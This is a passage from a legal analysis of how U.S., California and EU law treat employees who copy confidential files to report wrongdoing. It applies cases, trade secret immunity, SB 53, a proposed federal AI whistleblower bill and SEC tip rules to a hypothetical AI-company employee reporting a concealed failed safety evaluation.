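In *Vannoy v. Celanese Corporation* (2011), the U.S. Department of Labor's review board reversed that decision. It noted that Vannoy may have broken company policy, but that local police had investigated and no charges had followed. It also reasoned that Congress wanted whistleblowers to bring inside information to agencies, because it had created rewards for such information at the IRS and later at the Securities and Exchange Commission. The board recognized a "clear tension" between this aim and companies' legitimate confidentiality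 policies, and it sent the case back for a new hearing on whether the law protected these files and the way Vannoy had moved them.

Vannoy won in July 2013, according to Orrick's *Vannoy v. Celanese Corp*. A different administrative law judge held that removing the documents was protected, was not unlawful and did not give Celanese a valid reason to fire him, as The Employment Law Group reported. This is probably the most favorable outcome for an employee among the leading cases, but Vannoy waited more than five years for it, and an administrative law judge's ruling does not bind the federal courts.

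### Protection from the employer but not from a prosecutor

Ivonne Saavedra was a clerk for the school board in North Bergen, New Jersey, and supported a team that assessed children with learning disabilities. She sued the board in 2009, alleging discrimination and retaliation. During the case, her lawyer gave the board copies of confidential documents she had taken from its offices. The state said she took 367 pupil records, including 69 originals now missing from the board's files. The documents included a parent's bank statement and a school psychiatrist's appointment schedule with pupils' names. The board told the county prosecutor, and a grand jury indicted her for theft and official misconduct.

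In *State v. Ivonne Saavedra* (2015), the New Jersey Supreme Court rejected Saavedra's argument that *Quinlan* had made it legal to take documents for a discrimination case. Justice Patterson wrote that *Quinlan* concerned only whether an employer had unlawfully retaliated, not criminal law. The factors that might protect an employee from being fired therefore do not prevent a prosecution.

The court left Saavedra a defence, but she would have to put it to a jury as a criminal defendant. Under New Jersey law, a person who honestly believed that they had a right to take property is not guilty of theft. A jury considering this "claim of right" could look at much the same kinds of facts as in *Quinlan*, such as the contents of the documents, the privacy interests involved, how she got access and why she did not request the documents in discovery.

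Justice Albin dissented, partly because he thought the prosecutor had kept the grand jury from learning why she took the records. He also called the *Quinlan* test too vague for employees to know in advance what they may do, and said that whistleblowers should not have to play "Russian roulette with their careers or their liberty". Vagueness is a stronger objection in a criminal case than in a dispute over a dismissal, because people should be able to know beforehand whether an act is a crime.

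Some features of the case would not apply to an employee of an AI company. Only a public servant can commit official misconduct, and the theft charge concerned public records. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, which makes it harder to argue that the employee meant to deprive the owner of it. But copying can be enough for the federal crime of trade secret theft.

### How much each factor counts

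Relevance to the employee's claim seems to matter most. Judge McKeague, who agreed with the result in *Niswander*, wrote separately to question how taking documents with no possible relevance to a claim could ever be reasonable, regardless of the other factors. Quinlan's most useful document was an appraisal of the man promoted over her. In *Saavedra*, by contrast, Patterson observed that the records were about pupils, although the lawsuit was about pay and working conditions.

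Neither the six-factor test nor the seven-factor test includes the number of documents taken. That number counted heavily against Cafasso, but mainly because it showed that she had not selected which files to take. The number of documents is also a poor measure of harm. Vannoy's 33 documents for the IRS were a modest collection, but a single spreadsheet-sized file could expose 1,600 people to identity theft.

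Two older cases that Gilman compared show that the outcome can depend on how an employee got the documents and who saw them. On the night he learned he had missed a promotion, an employee named O'Day searched his supervisor's office and found a file marked "personal/sensitive" in a closed desk drawer. He copied it and showed it to a colleague, and he lost his retaliation claim. Another employee, Kempcke, found documents suggesting age discrimination on a computer his company had assigned to him, gave them to his lawyer and refused to return them. The appeals court allowed his claim to go ahead.

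Most whistleblowers are somewhere between the two. They have permission to open the files but start looking because they already suspect something, and *Niswander* counts that search against them. This seems harsh, since someone who notices one false statement has good reason to check whether it was a mistake. Erhart's job helped him here, because an auditor is supposed to look for problems. An employee whose job is to test models could make a similar argument about test results, but not about unrelated research.

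The judges in *Niswander* disagreed most clearly about how much weight to give an employee's alternatives. McKeague thought an employee who could preserve the evidence without breaking the employer's policy must do so. Gilman answered in a separate opinion that this would let one factor override the other five. For example, an employee who reasonably believed she was facing discrimination might act reasonably in taking confidential papers to a lawyer for advice, even if she had another option.

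The usual alternatives to taking documents also suit people suing their employer better than people reporting to an agency. The court in *Saavedra* explained that a New Jersey litigant can demand documents in discovery and ask a judge to preserve evidence before filing a case. A judge can then remove private details from the documents or restrict who sees them. A whistleblower with no lawsuit has none of these tools and must rely on the agency to demand the documents in time. Anyone can take notes, and notes would have been enough for Niswander, who only wanted to remember some incidents. But they are much weaker evidence when the dispute is about what a document said.

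### One evaluation report or the whole repository

*Niswander* was a discrimination case, so a court would have to borrow its test to apply it to the employee with the failed AI evaluation. Suppose the employee sends a regulator only the evaluation report. It would help the employee that they had permission to open the report, that the recipient is an official body, and that the report directly contradicts the company's public statement. The company's confidentiality policy and the lack of any formal request for the report would count against the employee. The employee could instead take notes on the score and where the report is stored, but the notes would not prove much if the company denied the failure or edited the file. Most courts using this test would probably find the disclosure reasonable.

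A copy of the whole code repository would be much harder to defend, even if the employee had the same access and sent it to the same regulator. Most of the code would be irrelevant to whether the model failed, and some of it could be very valuable to a rival. Like Cafasso, the employee would be unable to explain why each part was needed. The employee would also have a good alternative. Repositories normally give every saved version a unique identifier, so the employee could write down the identifier of the version used in the test and let the regulator demand that version from the company. If the employee suspected that someone had altered the scoring, copying the few files that calculate the score would be easier to justify than copying the rest.

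## How far does trade secret immunity protect a whistleblower?

An employee cannot be sure how the tests in *Niswander* and *Quinlan* will apply until a court rules. Congress tried to provide more certainty in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which let companies sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets but also gave whistleblowers immunity. The immunity, in 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), covers criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade secret law.

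### What each phrase requires

A whistleblower must make the disclosure "in confidence", which the section does not define. An employee who sends files to an agency's whistleblower office and marks them confidential should meet this condition, while one who reads them out at a public hearing would not. Even a disclosure to a proper recipient can lead to a dispute. In *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018), an employee used company information in complaints to a state agency. According to a later Ohio ruling, *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), a federal judge in California could not tell from the early court papers whether she had complained in confidence, so the judge let the employer's claim continue.

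An employee may disclose a trade secret to attorneys and to federal, state or local government officials, "directly or indirectly", for example through a lawyer. A person may also include a secret in a court filing that is sealed from the public. Before 2016, the law protected only reports to an agency with authority over the suspected violation, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. Congress dropped that condition, so an employee who picks the wrong agency keeps the immunity. This helps in AI, where it is often unclear which agency is responsible for a model's safety. But the immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside researchers, or apparently to foreign regulators.

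The purpose must be "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation. Read literally, this could exclude an employee who also wanted revenge or a reward. Judge Philip Calabrese rejected a similar argument in *FirstEnergy*, and on his reading "solely" depends more on what people do with the secrets than on their motives. Michael Pircio worked for a firm that provided audit services to FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. According to the two companies, he downloaded 57 files after his firm fired him and gave them to his lawyer, who passed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies suggested that his motives were mixed. Calabrese held that this made no difference, because nobody had alleged that the files went to anyone except the lawyer and the government.

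The employee needs only to suspect a "violation of law", which can be any law, and the suspicion need not be correct. But an employee who thinks a model is dangerous, and accepts that releasing it would be legal, has no violation to report. Bullock and Arnold worried about this gap.

The lack of a limit on quantity may well be deliberate. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act*, the law professor Peter Menell writes that, before 2016, some courts required whistleblowers to show that they had handed over only relevant information, and that such requirements seemed likely to discourage people from coming forward. Courts still consider the amount, however, when they judge an employee's purpose.

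### Deciding immunity before there is any evidence

Timothy Loftus was director of disability insurance benefits at Unum Group, an American insurer. In September 2016, a company lawyer interviewed him during an internal investigation of how Unum handled claims. Within days, security cameras recorded him leaving the office with boxes and a shopping bag full of documents. He refused to return them, and his lawyer told Unum they might be evidence in government inquiries. Unum sued him for trade secret misappropriation and for conversion. Loftus asked the court to dismiss the trade secret claims, arguing that he had given the documents to his lawyer to investigate suspected violations.

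In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), Judge Timothy Hillman refused to dismiss Unum's suit on the basis of trade secret immunity. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss normally has to accept the facts alleged in the employer's complaint, since the parties have not yet exchanged any evidence. Hillman could not tell which documents Loftus had taken, whether he had given all of them to his lawyer or whether he planned to use them for anything else. Loftus also had not filed a whistleblower suit that might have explained why he needed them.

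Hillman then ordered Loftus to deliver the documents to the court, destroy all copies and disclose under oath whether anyone else had received them. He based this order on the conversion claim, which the immunity does not cover. The case closed less than three months later, in February 2017, according to the court records site PacerMonitor, so Loftus almost certainly never had a trial about his purpose.

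An employee won at the same stage in *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), in federal court in Pennsylvania. Wendy Christian had sued the drug company Lannett for sex and disability discrimination after it fired her. Under a discovery order in that case, she gave her lawyers more than 22,000 pages of company documents she had kept. Lannett responded with a trade secret claim, which the judge dismissed because the immunity covered what she had given her lawyers. *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* (2018), by the law firm Foley & Lardner, points out that the ruling treated an ordinary discrimination complaint as a "suspected violation of law". Christian kept her immunity despite the large number of pages, but she was obeying a court order in an existing lawsuit, and few whistleblowers are in that position.

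In *Argos v. Young* (2019), irrelevant documents did count against the employee. Christopher Young worked for Argos, a concrete supplier, and allegedly printed documents in secret, photographed emails and recorded private conversations. In 2013 he filed a whistleblower suit accusing the company of price fixing, but the federal and state governments declined to pursue it, and he dropped it in 2016. Argos fired him around that time, and he joined a competitor. Two years later, Argos sued both him and the competitor.

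Young argued that he had copied the documents for his lawyer to use in the whistleblower suit. A federal judge in Georgia refused to dismiss the trade secret claim against him, because Argos alleged that much of the material had nothing to do with price fixing. *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update* (2020), from the law firm Berman Fink Van Horn, called the ruling apparently sound but warned that the immunity would mean little if an employer could defeat it simply by alleging that some documents were irrelevant. Young's job with a competitor gave the court another reason to want evidence of why he copied the documents, though Argos's two-year delay suggests it was not very worried about its secrets.

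Early rulings like these gave companies a reason to sue first. In Temple Law School's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers*, two company-side lawyers compared four cases and found that only Christian had established immunity at the start. She was also the only employee who had sued before her employer did. The lawyers advised companies to sue first because the complaint limits which facts a judge can consider on a motion to dismiss.

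### Immunity from a lawsuit or a defence within it

Menell argues that the *Loftus* decision subjected the employee to the kind of lawsuit Congress meant to prevent. He quotes Senator Charles Grassley, a co-sponsor of the immunity, as saying that whistleblowers "won't be slapped with allegations of trade secret theft" for exposing misconduct responsibly. An employee who wins after a year of litigation has still paid for a lawyer and may have struggled to find work. Menell also objects that Hillman's order could reveal to Unum whether Loftus had gone to the government before any investigation was ready to become public.

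Zachary Kitts, a lawyer who writes about whistleblower cases, agreed with Hillman. In *Defend Trade Secrets Act litigation in federal courts*, Kitts (2016) argued that a judge can almost never decide such a defence on a motion to dismiss, because it depends on why the employee disclosed the documents, and the employer's complaint is unlikely to establish that. Kitts also thought Loftus had brought the trouble on himself, since Kitts saw no good reason for him to remove so many boxes.

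Kitts is probably right about procedure, but courts can still decide early whether immunity applies. In *FirstEnergy*, the companies had attached to their complaint a letter in which Pircio's lawyer stated that Pircio had shared the files only with him and, through him, with government officials. Calabrese agreed that immunity is a defence, but he found that the letter established that defence and dismissed the trade secret claims. The companies' speculation about what discovery might uncover was not enough to prevent dismissal.

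Most employers will be more careful about what they attach. Menell proposes that once an employee swears that they shared the documents only with permitted recipients and for a permitted purpose, the employer should have to produce concrete evidence that they didn't. A judge could do this by ruling on sworn statements early in the case. The employee would still have to pay a lawyer, but for a much shorter dispute.

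### Claims outside the immunity

The immunity expressly covers "disclosure", not acquisition. The companies in *FirstEnergy* argued that they could therefore sue Pircio for opening files unrelated to his work. Judge Calabrese thought it could be nonsensical to protect a whistleblower for handing over a secret but not for obtaining it. He also noted that the statute defines "improper means" of acquisition as theft, bribery and similar acts, and does not mention exceeding one's permission to view files. This result is sensible, but it may not protect other whistleblowers. The companies had not accused Pircio of theft, as another employer could, and other judges do not have to follow a trial court's ruling.

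The section also preserves liability for other illegal acts, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means", so an employer can still sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Such a claim failed against Pircio because the federal appeals court covering Ohio applies the Act to hackers rather than to insiders who misuse access they already have. The Supreme Court adopted a similarly narrow reading later in 2021. An employee who opens a folder with their own login is therefore fairly safe from such a claim, unlike one who uses a colleague's password.

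Contracts are probably the larger risk, because the immunity applies only to trade secret law. The immunity did limit the contract claim against Pircio, but only because his employment agreement repeated the statutory wording. Companies have a reason to mention the immunity in their agreements, because under the U.S. Code, an employer that does not notify an employee of it cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that employee in a federal trade secret suit.

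The 2024 ruling in *United States ex rel. Cooley v. ERMI, LLC* shows how a contract claim against a whistleblower can survive. Elizabeth Cooley, the chief compliance officer of a medical equipment company, sued the company under the False Claims Act, and the company countersued her for keeping confidential documents. Her agreement allowed her to give the government information about conduct she reasonably believed was illegal. Judge Thomas Thrash noted that this exception would not protect her if she had kept documents she never gave to the government. He let the claim continue, even though the company had not identified any unrelated document in her possession.

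The company may still struggle to win much money, because employers generally have to prove that the employee's conduct harmed them, according to *Whistleblowers And Trade Secrets* (2023) by Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers. But an employee who keeps files can remain at risk for years. The time limit for a federal trade secret claim is three years, and the National Law Review's *DTSA Statute of Limitations and Reasonable Diligence in Employee Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2025) describes a case in which the court started counting when a former employee produced the files in another lawsuit, rather than when he copied them.

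The law gives much less protection to people who go to the press. Joshua Callington worked for UL, auditing working conditions at suppliers. He was a named source for a December 2023 *New York Times* article about auditors who failed to detect migrant child labour. UL found that he had moved more than 76,000 documents to his own storage accounts and given some of them to the newspaper. It fired him and sued him over trade secrets and breach of contract, among other claims.

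In August 2025, federal judge Andrea Wood in Illinois agreed that Callington had spoken on a matter of public interest but refused to excuse him from his confidentiality agreements, according to Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025). She reasoned that whistleblower laws protect disclosures to authorities or in official proceedings, and do not create a public policy in favour of giving confidential documents to newspapers. Her reasoning depends on who received the documents, so giving a newspaper even one might have led to the same result.

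Suppose the employee with the failed AI evaluation suspects that the company's false announcement broke consumer protection law. If they send the evaluation report in confidence to an official in the state attorney general's office, the immunity should cover the disclosure. It could also cover the model weights, which the EU Directive would almost certainly treat as superfluous. If the company sued, it would argue that nobody needs the weights to report a false statement, and a judge might let the case continue to find out why the employee sent them. The employee could give the same material to a lawyer before deciding whether to report anything, because the immunity also covers investigating a suspected violation. An outside AI evaluator might understand the test transcripts better than the lawyer or the official, but is not a permitted recipient. The employee would do better to give the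 transcripts to the official and suggest that the agency consult the evaluator, since federal trade secret law does not prohibit otherwise lawful activity by a government body.

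## How do whistleblower laws written for AI treat confidential technical material?

Federal trade secret immunity applies in every industry, but it doesn't protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. Some legislators have tried to close that gap for AI companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) protects certain employees of companies that train the largest models. It builds on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover AI workers nationwide. In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive, including its necessity test, to people who report breaches of the Act, rather than creating separate rules for AI.

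Neither the California laws nor the federal bill limits how much technical detail an employee may disclose, and none of them has a rule on copying or keeping files. Employees can't safely treat this as permission, because a law that forbids punishing someone for "disclosing information" leaves a court to decide whether the information includes a copy of the evaluation code.

| | SB 53 (§ 1107.1) | California's general law (§ 1102.5) | Federal bill (S. 1792) | EU AI Act, Article 87 |
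|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | All employees | Current and former employees and independent contractors | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors |
| **What they may report** | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Violations of laws and regulations | AI-related violations of federal law; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let others acquire advanced AI | Breaches of the AI Act |
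| **Permitted recipients** | State Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues with power to investigate | Government agencies, public inquiries, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | The employer and designated authorities; the public under certain conditions |
| **Limit on the amount** | None | None | None | Reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary |
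| **Trade secrets** | No exception | Employers may act against employees who violate trade secret confidentiality | No provision | Disclosure is lawful if it meets the Directive's conditions |
| **Confidentiality after receipt** | Exempt from public records requests; state officials must consider secrecy and security before passing reports on | No provision | No provision | Authorities may use trade secrets only for proper follow-up |

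### Reporting a danger or a false statement in California

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main protection is for a "covered employee", which is vaguely defined. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two readings. The term could cover everyone who works on information security, because critical safety incidents include the theft of model weights if it leads to a loss of property. A court could also limit it to the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Neither reading protects contractors, though one who works full-time for a single company might persuade a court that they are an employee.

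A covered employee may report a danger even if the company has broken no law, but the danger has to result from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model also has to cause the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a person doesn't count, however large.

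The other option is to report a violation of SB 53 itself. The law prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million). Any employee may report such a statement, because section 1102.5 covers violations of every state law.

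An employee can show that a company made a false statement with two documents, the public announcement and the internal result that contradicts it. To show that a model could contribute to fifty deaths, the employee may need transcripts and an expert's estimate of what an attacker could do with them. SB 53 requires reasonable cause to believe, not proof, but an employee worried about meeting the fifty-death threshold has a reason to send more material, and more dangerous material. Where both reports are possible, it is usually better to lead with the false statement.

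### The trade secret exception

California's general whistleblower law has an exception that could leave many technical reports unprotected. Under section 1102.5(g), the section does not apply when employers act against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secret information. Read literally, this lets a company punish an employee for revealing a trade secret to the police, even as evidence of a crime.

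But the trade-secret exception in section 1102.5 applies only to "this section", and SB 53's new protections are in section 1107.1. That section forbids any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from disclosing protected information, and it has no exception for trade secrets. Suppose a safety researcher and a salesperson at the same company each send the Attorney General the same piece of evaluation code to show that the company misreported a test. The researcher can rely on section 1107.1, but the salesperson is almost certainly not a covered employee and has only section 1102.5, where the company can invoke the exception.

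A safety researcher has the better argument that the general law's exception for trade secrets does not apply under SB 53. The act mentions trade secrets in its provisions on companies' publications and the state's handling of reports, which suggests that the legislature deliberately left them out of the section on employees. The act also instructs courts to interpret it liberally. A company could answer that the legislature meant SB 53 to extend the general law, including the exception, since section 1107.1 refers to section 1102.5 more than once. It would also be odd for a safety researcher to have more freedom with secrets than an employee reporting a murder.

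Section 1107.1 forbids retaliation but does not grant immunity from lawsuits, even if the researcher is right. Another clause of SB 53 preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law", so a company could argue that it may still sue over the files. If it did, the federal immunity would protect the researcher from a trade secret claim over a confidential report to an official. The outcome of a contract claim is less certain, because section 1107.1 forbids a company to enforce a contract that prevents a protected disclosure but has no equivalent rule for a contract that only forbids copying files to a personal laptop.

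A company could also argue that it dismissed the employee for copying files, not for reporting. Once the employee shows that retaliation for reporting probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons". An employee who copied only the evaluation report could reply that the copying was part of the reporting, so it was not an independent reason. That reply would be much weaker for files that the employee never sent to anyone.

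The employee in the invented case is probably a covered employee if they work on dangerous-capability tests. If the model failed a test of help with biological weapons, the company's announcement looks like a false statement about catastrophic risk, and the evaluation report and internal messages would be enough to show it. If the model failed only a test of help with cyberattacks, the announcement might not concern catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. If the company is a large developer, it could still have broken a separate ban on false statements about its compliance with its published safety framework. The model's weights would not help prove either violation.

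### What companies may redact and officials must protect

The necessity test in SB 53 applies to companies rather than whistleblowers. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a model, summaries of their risk assessments and the results. A company may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

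This lets an employee disclose less. If a company has blacked out a failed test to avoid embarrassment, the employee can identify the passage and explain why the stated reason is false, without copying the text. An investigator then knows that the company is legally required to keep the original. But this requirement covers only what the company removed from a published document, not the full evaluation report behind a published summary.

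The California Legislature also exempted covered employees' reports from the state's Public Records Act, which journalists or rivals could otherwise have used to request them. It explained that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety. The Attorney General may share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. From January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an anonymized annual summary of the reports that leaves out secrets.

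Protection against theft or careless handling is weaker. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' own assessments of the risks from using their models internally, must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 imposes no such duty on the Attorney General for employees' reports, and LawAI criticizes the law for not requiring confidentiality or anonymity when employees report to outside authorities. The public records exemption covers only reports made under SB 53's own whistleblower chapter, so a salesperson's report under section 1102.5 would need another exemption to be protected from disclosure.

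### What counts as a "lawful act"

The federal bill would forbid retaliation for "any lawful act" of providing information about AI violations or security vulnerabilities. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same phrase, which two administrative law judges read in opposite ways in Vannoy's case. The bill would bring the same dispute to AI companies, because it does not define a lawful act or set a rule on obtaining documents.

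An employee who opens a file with their own login and sends it to a regulator would probably be acting lawfully, but probably not if they borrowed a colleague's password to open it. The case is less clear when an employee breaks a company rule by copying a file to a personal device. The bill provides that no contract can waive the rights it creates, so a company could hardly argue that a nondisclosure agreement made the report itself unlawful. But if the right to provide information does not include a right to copy files, a contract could still forbid the copying.

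The bill protects employees who report any security failure that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. The most convincing proof of such a failure would be to take the model weights, but the bill protects acts done "in providing information", which is unlikely to cover that kind of demonstration. The English courts similarly refused to treat Evans's break-in at Bolton School as a disclosure. Describing the failure, such as a missing access control, would be safer for the employee and for everyone else.

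The bill also forbids discrimination in the terms of a person's employment or "post-employment", but does not mention lawsuits. A court might treat a baseless lawsuit over the files as retaliation, but the employee would have no express defence like the one in the EU Directive. The bill has no rule on how an agency or a member of Congress should store the material or whom they may show it to.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed the referral as the latest action. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual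 defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the best chance of getting a vote.

### Changes proposed in July 2026

Two nonprofits that work on AI risk and whistleblowing proposed many amendments. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object most strongly to the requirement that a company has failed "to appropriately respond" to a danger. An employee would have to show that the danger was real and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could cite any action, however small, as a response. Federal employees do not have to show that the response was inadequate.

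The wording would also affect how much material people take. An employee who has to show that a response was inadequate needs records of that response, such as meeting notes, plans for safeguards and messages between managers. Without that requirement, the test result alone might be enough.

Gitau and colleagues would also extend protection to anyone with access to a company's unreleased systems under a written agreement. This is aimed at outside evaluators, who may see that a company has reported only its good results but work for a separate organization, often without payment from the company. Gitau and colleagues also propose protecting reports of violations of state AI laws, since the bill covers only federal ones. Another amendment, modeled on a securities rule, would forbid companies to impede reports at all. The bill's ban on waivers helps employees who have already spoken up, but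 a broad nondisclosure agreement can deter someone who has never heard of the ban.

None of the amendments deals with taking or keeping files. This omission is especially serious for outside evaluators, whose agreements with developers may strictly limit what they can store. The amendment would protect them from retaliation but would not settle whether they could keep a transcript as evidence.

### The AI Act in Europe

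Article 87 of the AI Act extends the whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. Under the Act's timetable, the article began to apply on 2 August 2026. Before then, an employee had to show that the breach also fell within one of the directive's existing areas, such as product safety. The article adds no rule for technical material, so the necessity test applies to model weights and evaluation code as it does to accounting records.

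The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025, several months before that protection began. Gitau and colleagues describe it as the world's first whistleblowing channel specializing in AI. People can report anonymously, in any official EU language and any relevant format, and answer the Office's questions through a secure inbox. The inbox makes a short first report more practical, because an employee can describe a failed test, wait to hear which records the Office wants, and then cite that request as grounds for believing that the records were necessary.

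### New York and the federal drafts

New York regulates frontier developers through its RAISE Act, but people who report on those developers depend mainly on the state's general whistleblower law. According to LawAI, that law is broader than California's SB 53 because it extends to contractors and covers substantial dangers to public health or safety as well as violations of law. It can protect someone who warns of serious harm to a single person, whereas SB 53 requires a risk to more than fifty people.

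Congress could replace some of these state rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that would override, for three years, state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, including their whistleblower protection standards. The draft has its own whistleblower protections, and state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards.

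Section 1102.5 would probably survive, because it applies to every employer and does not specifically regulate AI. But an employee can use it only to report a violation of some law, so it would protect much less if Congress overrode SB 53's ban on false statements without enacting a similar one.

A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Negotiations had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three later proposals, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a federal regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation programme for advanced models, so an employee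 who knew of a concealed test result would have an obvious federal agency to tell. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators could also test the model themselves, while the other two bills rely on independent organizations.

### Officials only, or the public too?

SB 53 and the federal bill protect reports made to officials or within the company, but not those made to journalists or watchdog groups. Bullock and Arnold defend this restriction as a safeguard against trade secret theft. Lawmakers can also impose confidentiality duties on an agency in advance, which they cannot easily do for a newspaper's readers.

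The case for letting whistleblowers disclose to a wider range of recipients depends on whether officials can act on what they receive. LawAI doubts that California's officials can. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene against a danger that breaks no law, the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and in LawAI's view no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. An employee could therefore follow every rule and still send the evidence to an office that cannot act on it.

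Gitau and colleagues would therefore protect public disclosure in three situations: when earlier reports have not led to adequate action within a reasonable time, when the employee reasonably believes there is an imminent and serious danger, and when the employee reasonably believes that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment of evidence. They would still exclude classified information. They accept that protecting direct public disclosure would be new in American law, but argue that it would burden companies less than heavier regulation.

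These conditions resemble the EU Directive's, but the proposal leaves out the Directive's necessity test. As drafted, an employee facing an imminent danger could claim protection for publishing the full transcript of a biological weapons test that a model failed, including the instructions that made the failure alarming. There is a strong case for telling the public that a model failed and that officials did nothing, which a person can explain in a few sentences. The case for publishing the technical files is much weaker. If Congress adds public disclosure to the bill, it should limit what people may publish, even if it sets no limit on what they may send to a regulator.

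## What makes a tip specific enough for a regulator to act on?

An employee who reports only to officials still has to tell them enough for them to open a case. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws that protect investors, receives tens of thousands of tips a year and publishes its tip form, staff manual and award rules. In the invented case, the SEC could act only if the company's false announcement misled investors. This could happen at a private company raising money as well as at one listed on a stock exchange.

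### From the form to a subpoena

A whistleblower can send a tip through the SEC's website or on paper, using *Form TCR* ("tip, complaint or referral"). The form takes an hour and a half to fill in, by the official estimate. The tipster sets out the facts in detail and explains why they amount to a violation of securities law. The tipster also describes any materials they have as evidence and the "availability and location" of materials they do not have, so someone who has copied nothing can still complete this part.

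The tipster must also explain how they obtained the information, whether they reported the problem internally, and which documents could reveal their identity. Anyone who wants an award has to sign a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that the information is true to the best of their knowledge. Anonymous tips are allowed, but an anonymous tipster needs a lawyer to qualify for an award.

The SEC's *Filing Guidance and Confidentiality* (2017) lists "any relevant documentation" among the critical information in a tip, along with who was involved and how, why and when the conduct occurred. Under the same guidance, nobody has to provide more than they wish, so documents help a tip but are not required.

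At least two SEC lawyers evaluate each tip, according to the National Law Review. Under the SEC's *Enforcement Manual* (2026), which guides staff but does not bind the agency, they look for apparent reliability, detail and a potential violation. They usually forward complaints that seem "credible, probative, and substantive" to investigators, who may open a "matter under inquiry". This is a preliminary look at the facts, which staff should normally close or turn into a full investigation within 60 days. The manual sets a deliberately low threshold for opening one so that partial information does not discourage staff, since the purpose is to gather more.

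SEC staff need better reasons to open a full investigation. They consider whether the facts suggest fraud or other serious misconduct, how much investors lost or could lose, whether the conduct is continuing and whether the time limit for bringing a case has passed. For the employee with the failed evaluation, the size and date of a share sale could therefore matter more to the SEC than another fifty pages about the model.

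SEC investigators cannot issue subpoenas, which compel people to testify or hand over documents, until the Commission approves a formal order. Senior enforcement staff could once issue these orders themselves, but since March 2025 the full Commission has had to vote on each one, according to Arnold & Porter's *What You Need to Know About the SEC's Enforcement Manual Update* (2026). Without a formal order, staff can still ask the company to preserve documents and provide them voluntarily.

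A tip that only points to evidence depends on the company keeping that evidence until investigators can demand it. Companies have a strong reason to keep it, because under federal law, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not yet begun. But this penalty does not restore records that someone has already deleted.

### What the award rule rewards

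The SEC's whistleblower award rule is probably the closest thing in American law to a definition of a useful tip. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in cases where sanctions exceed $1 million. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a tip can qualify if it was "sufficiently specific, credible, and timely" to cause staff to open an examination or investigation, and the SEC then won a case based at least partly on the conduct reported. A tip about something the SEC is already investigating can also qualify, but it must have contributed significantly to the case.

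The rule does not require documents. It measures specificity by a tip's effect on staff, which gives little guidance to someone deciding what to send. Still, it implies that a tip is specific enough when it lets an investigator take the next step, which may be well before anyone could prove the case in court. The information must also come from the person's own knowledge or analysis, so an employee who read the evaluation report has a stronger claim than one who only heard about it.

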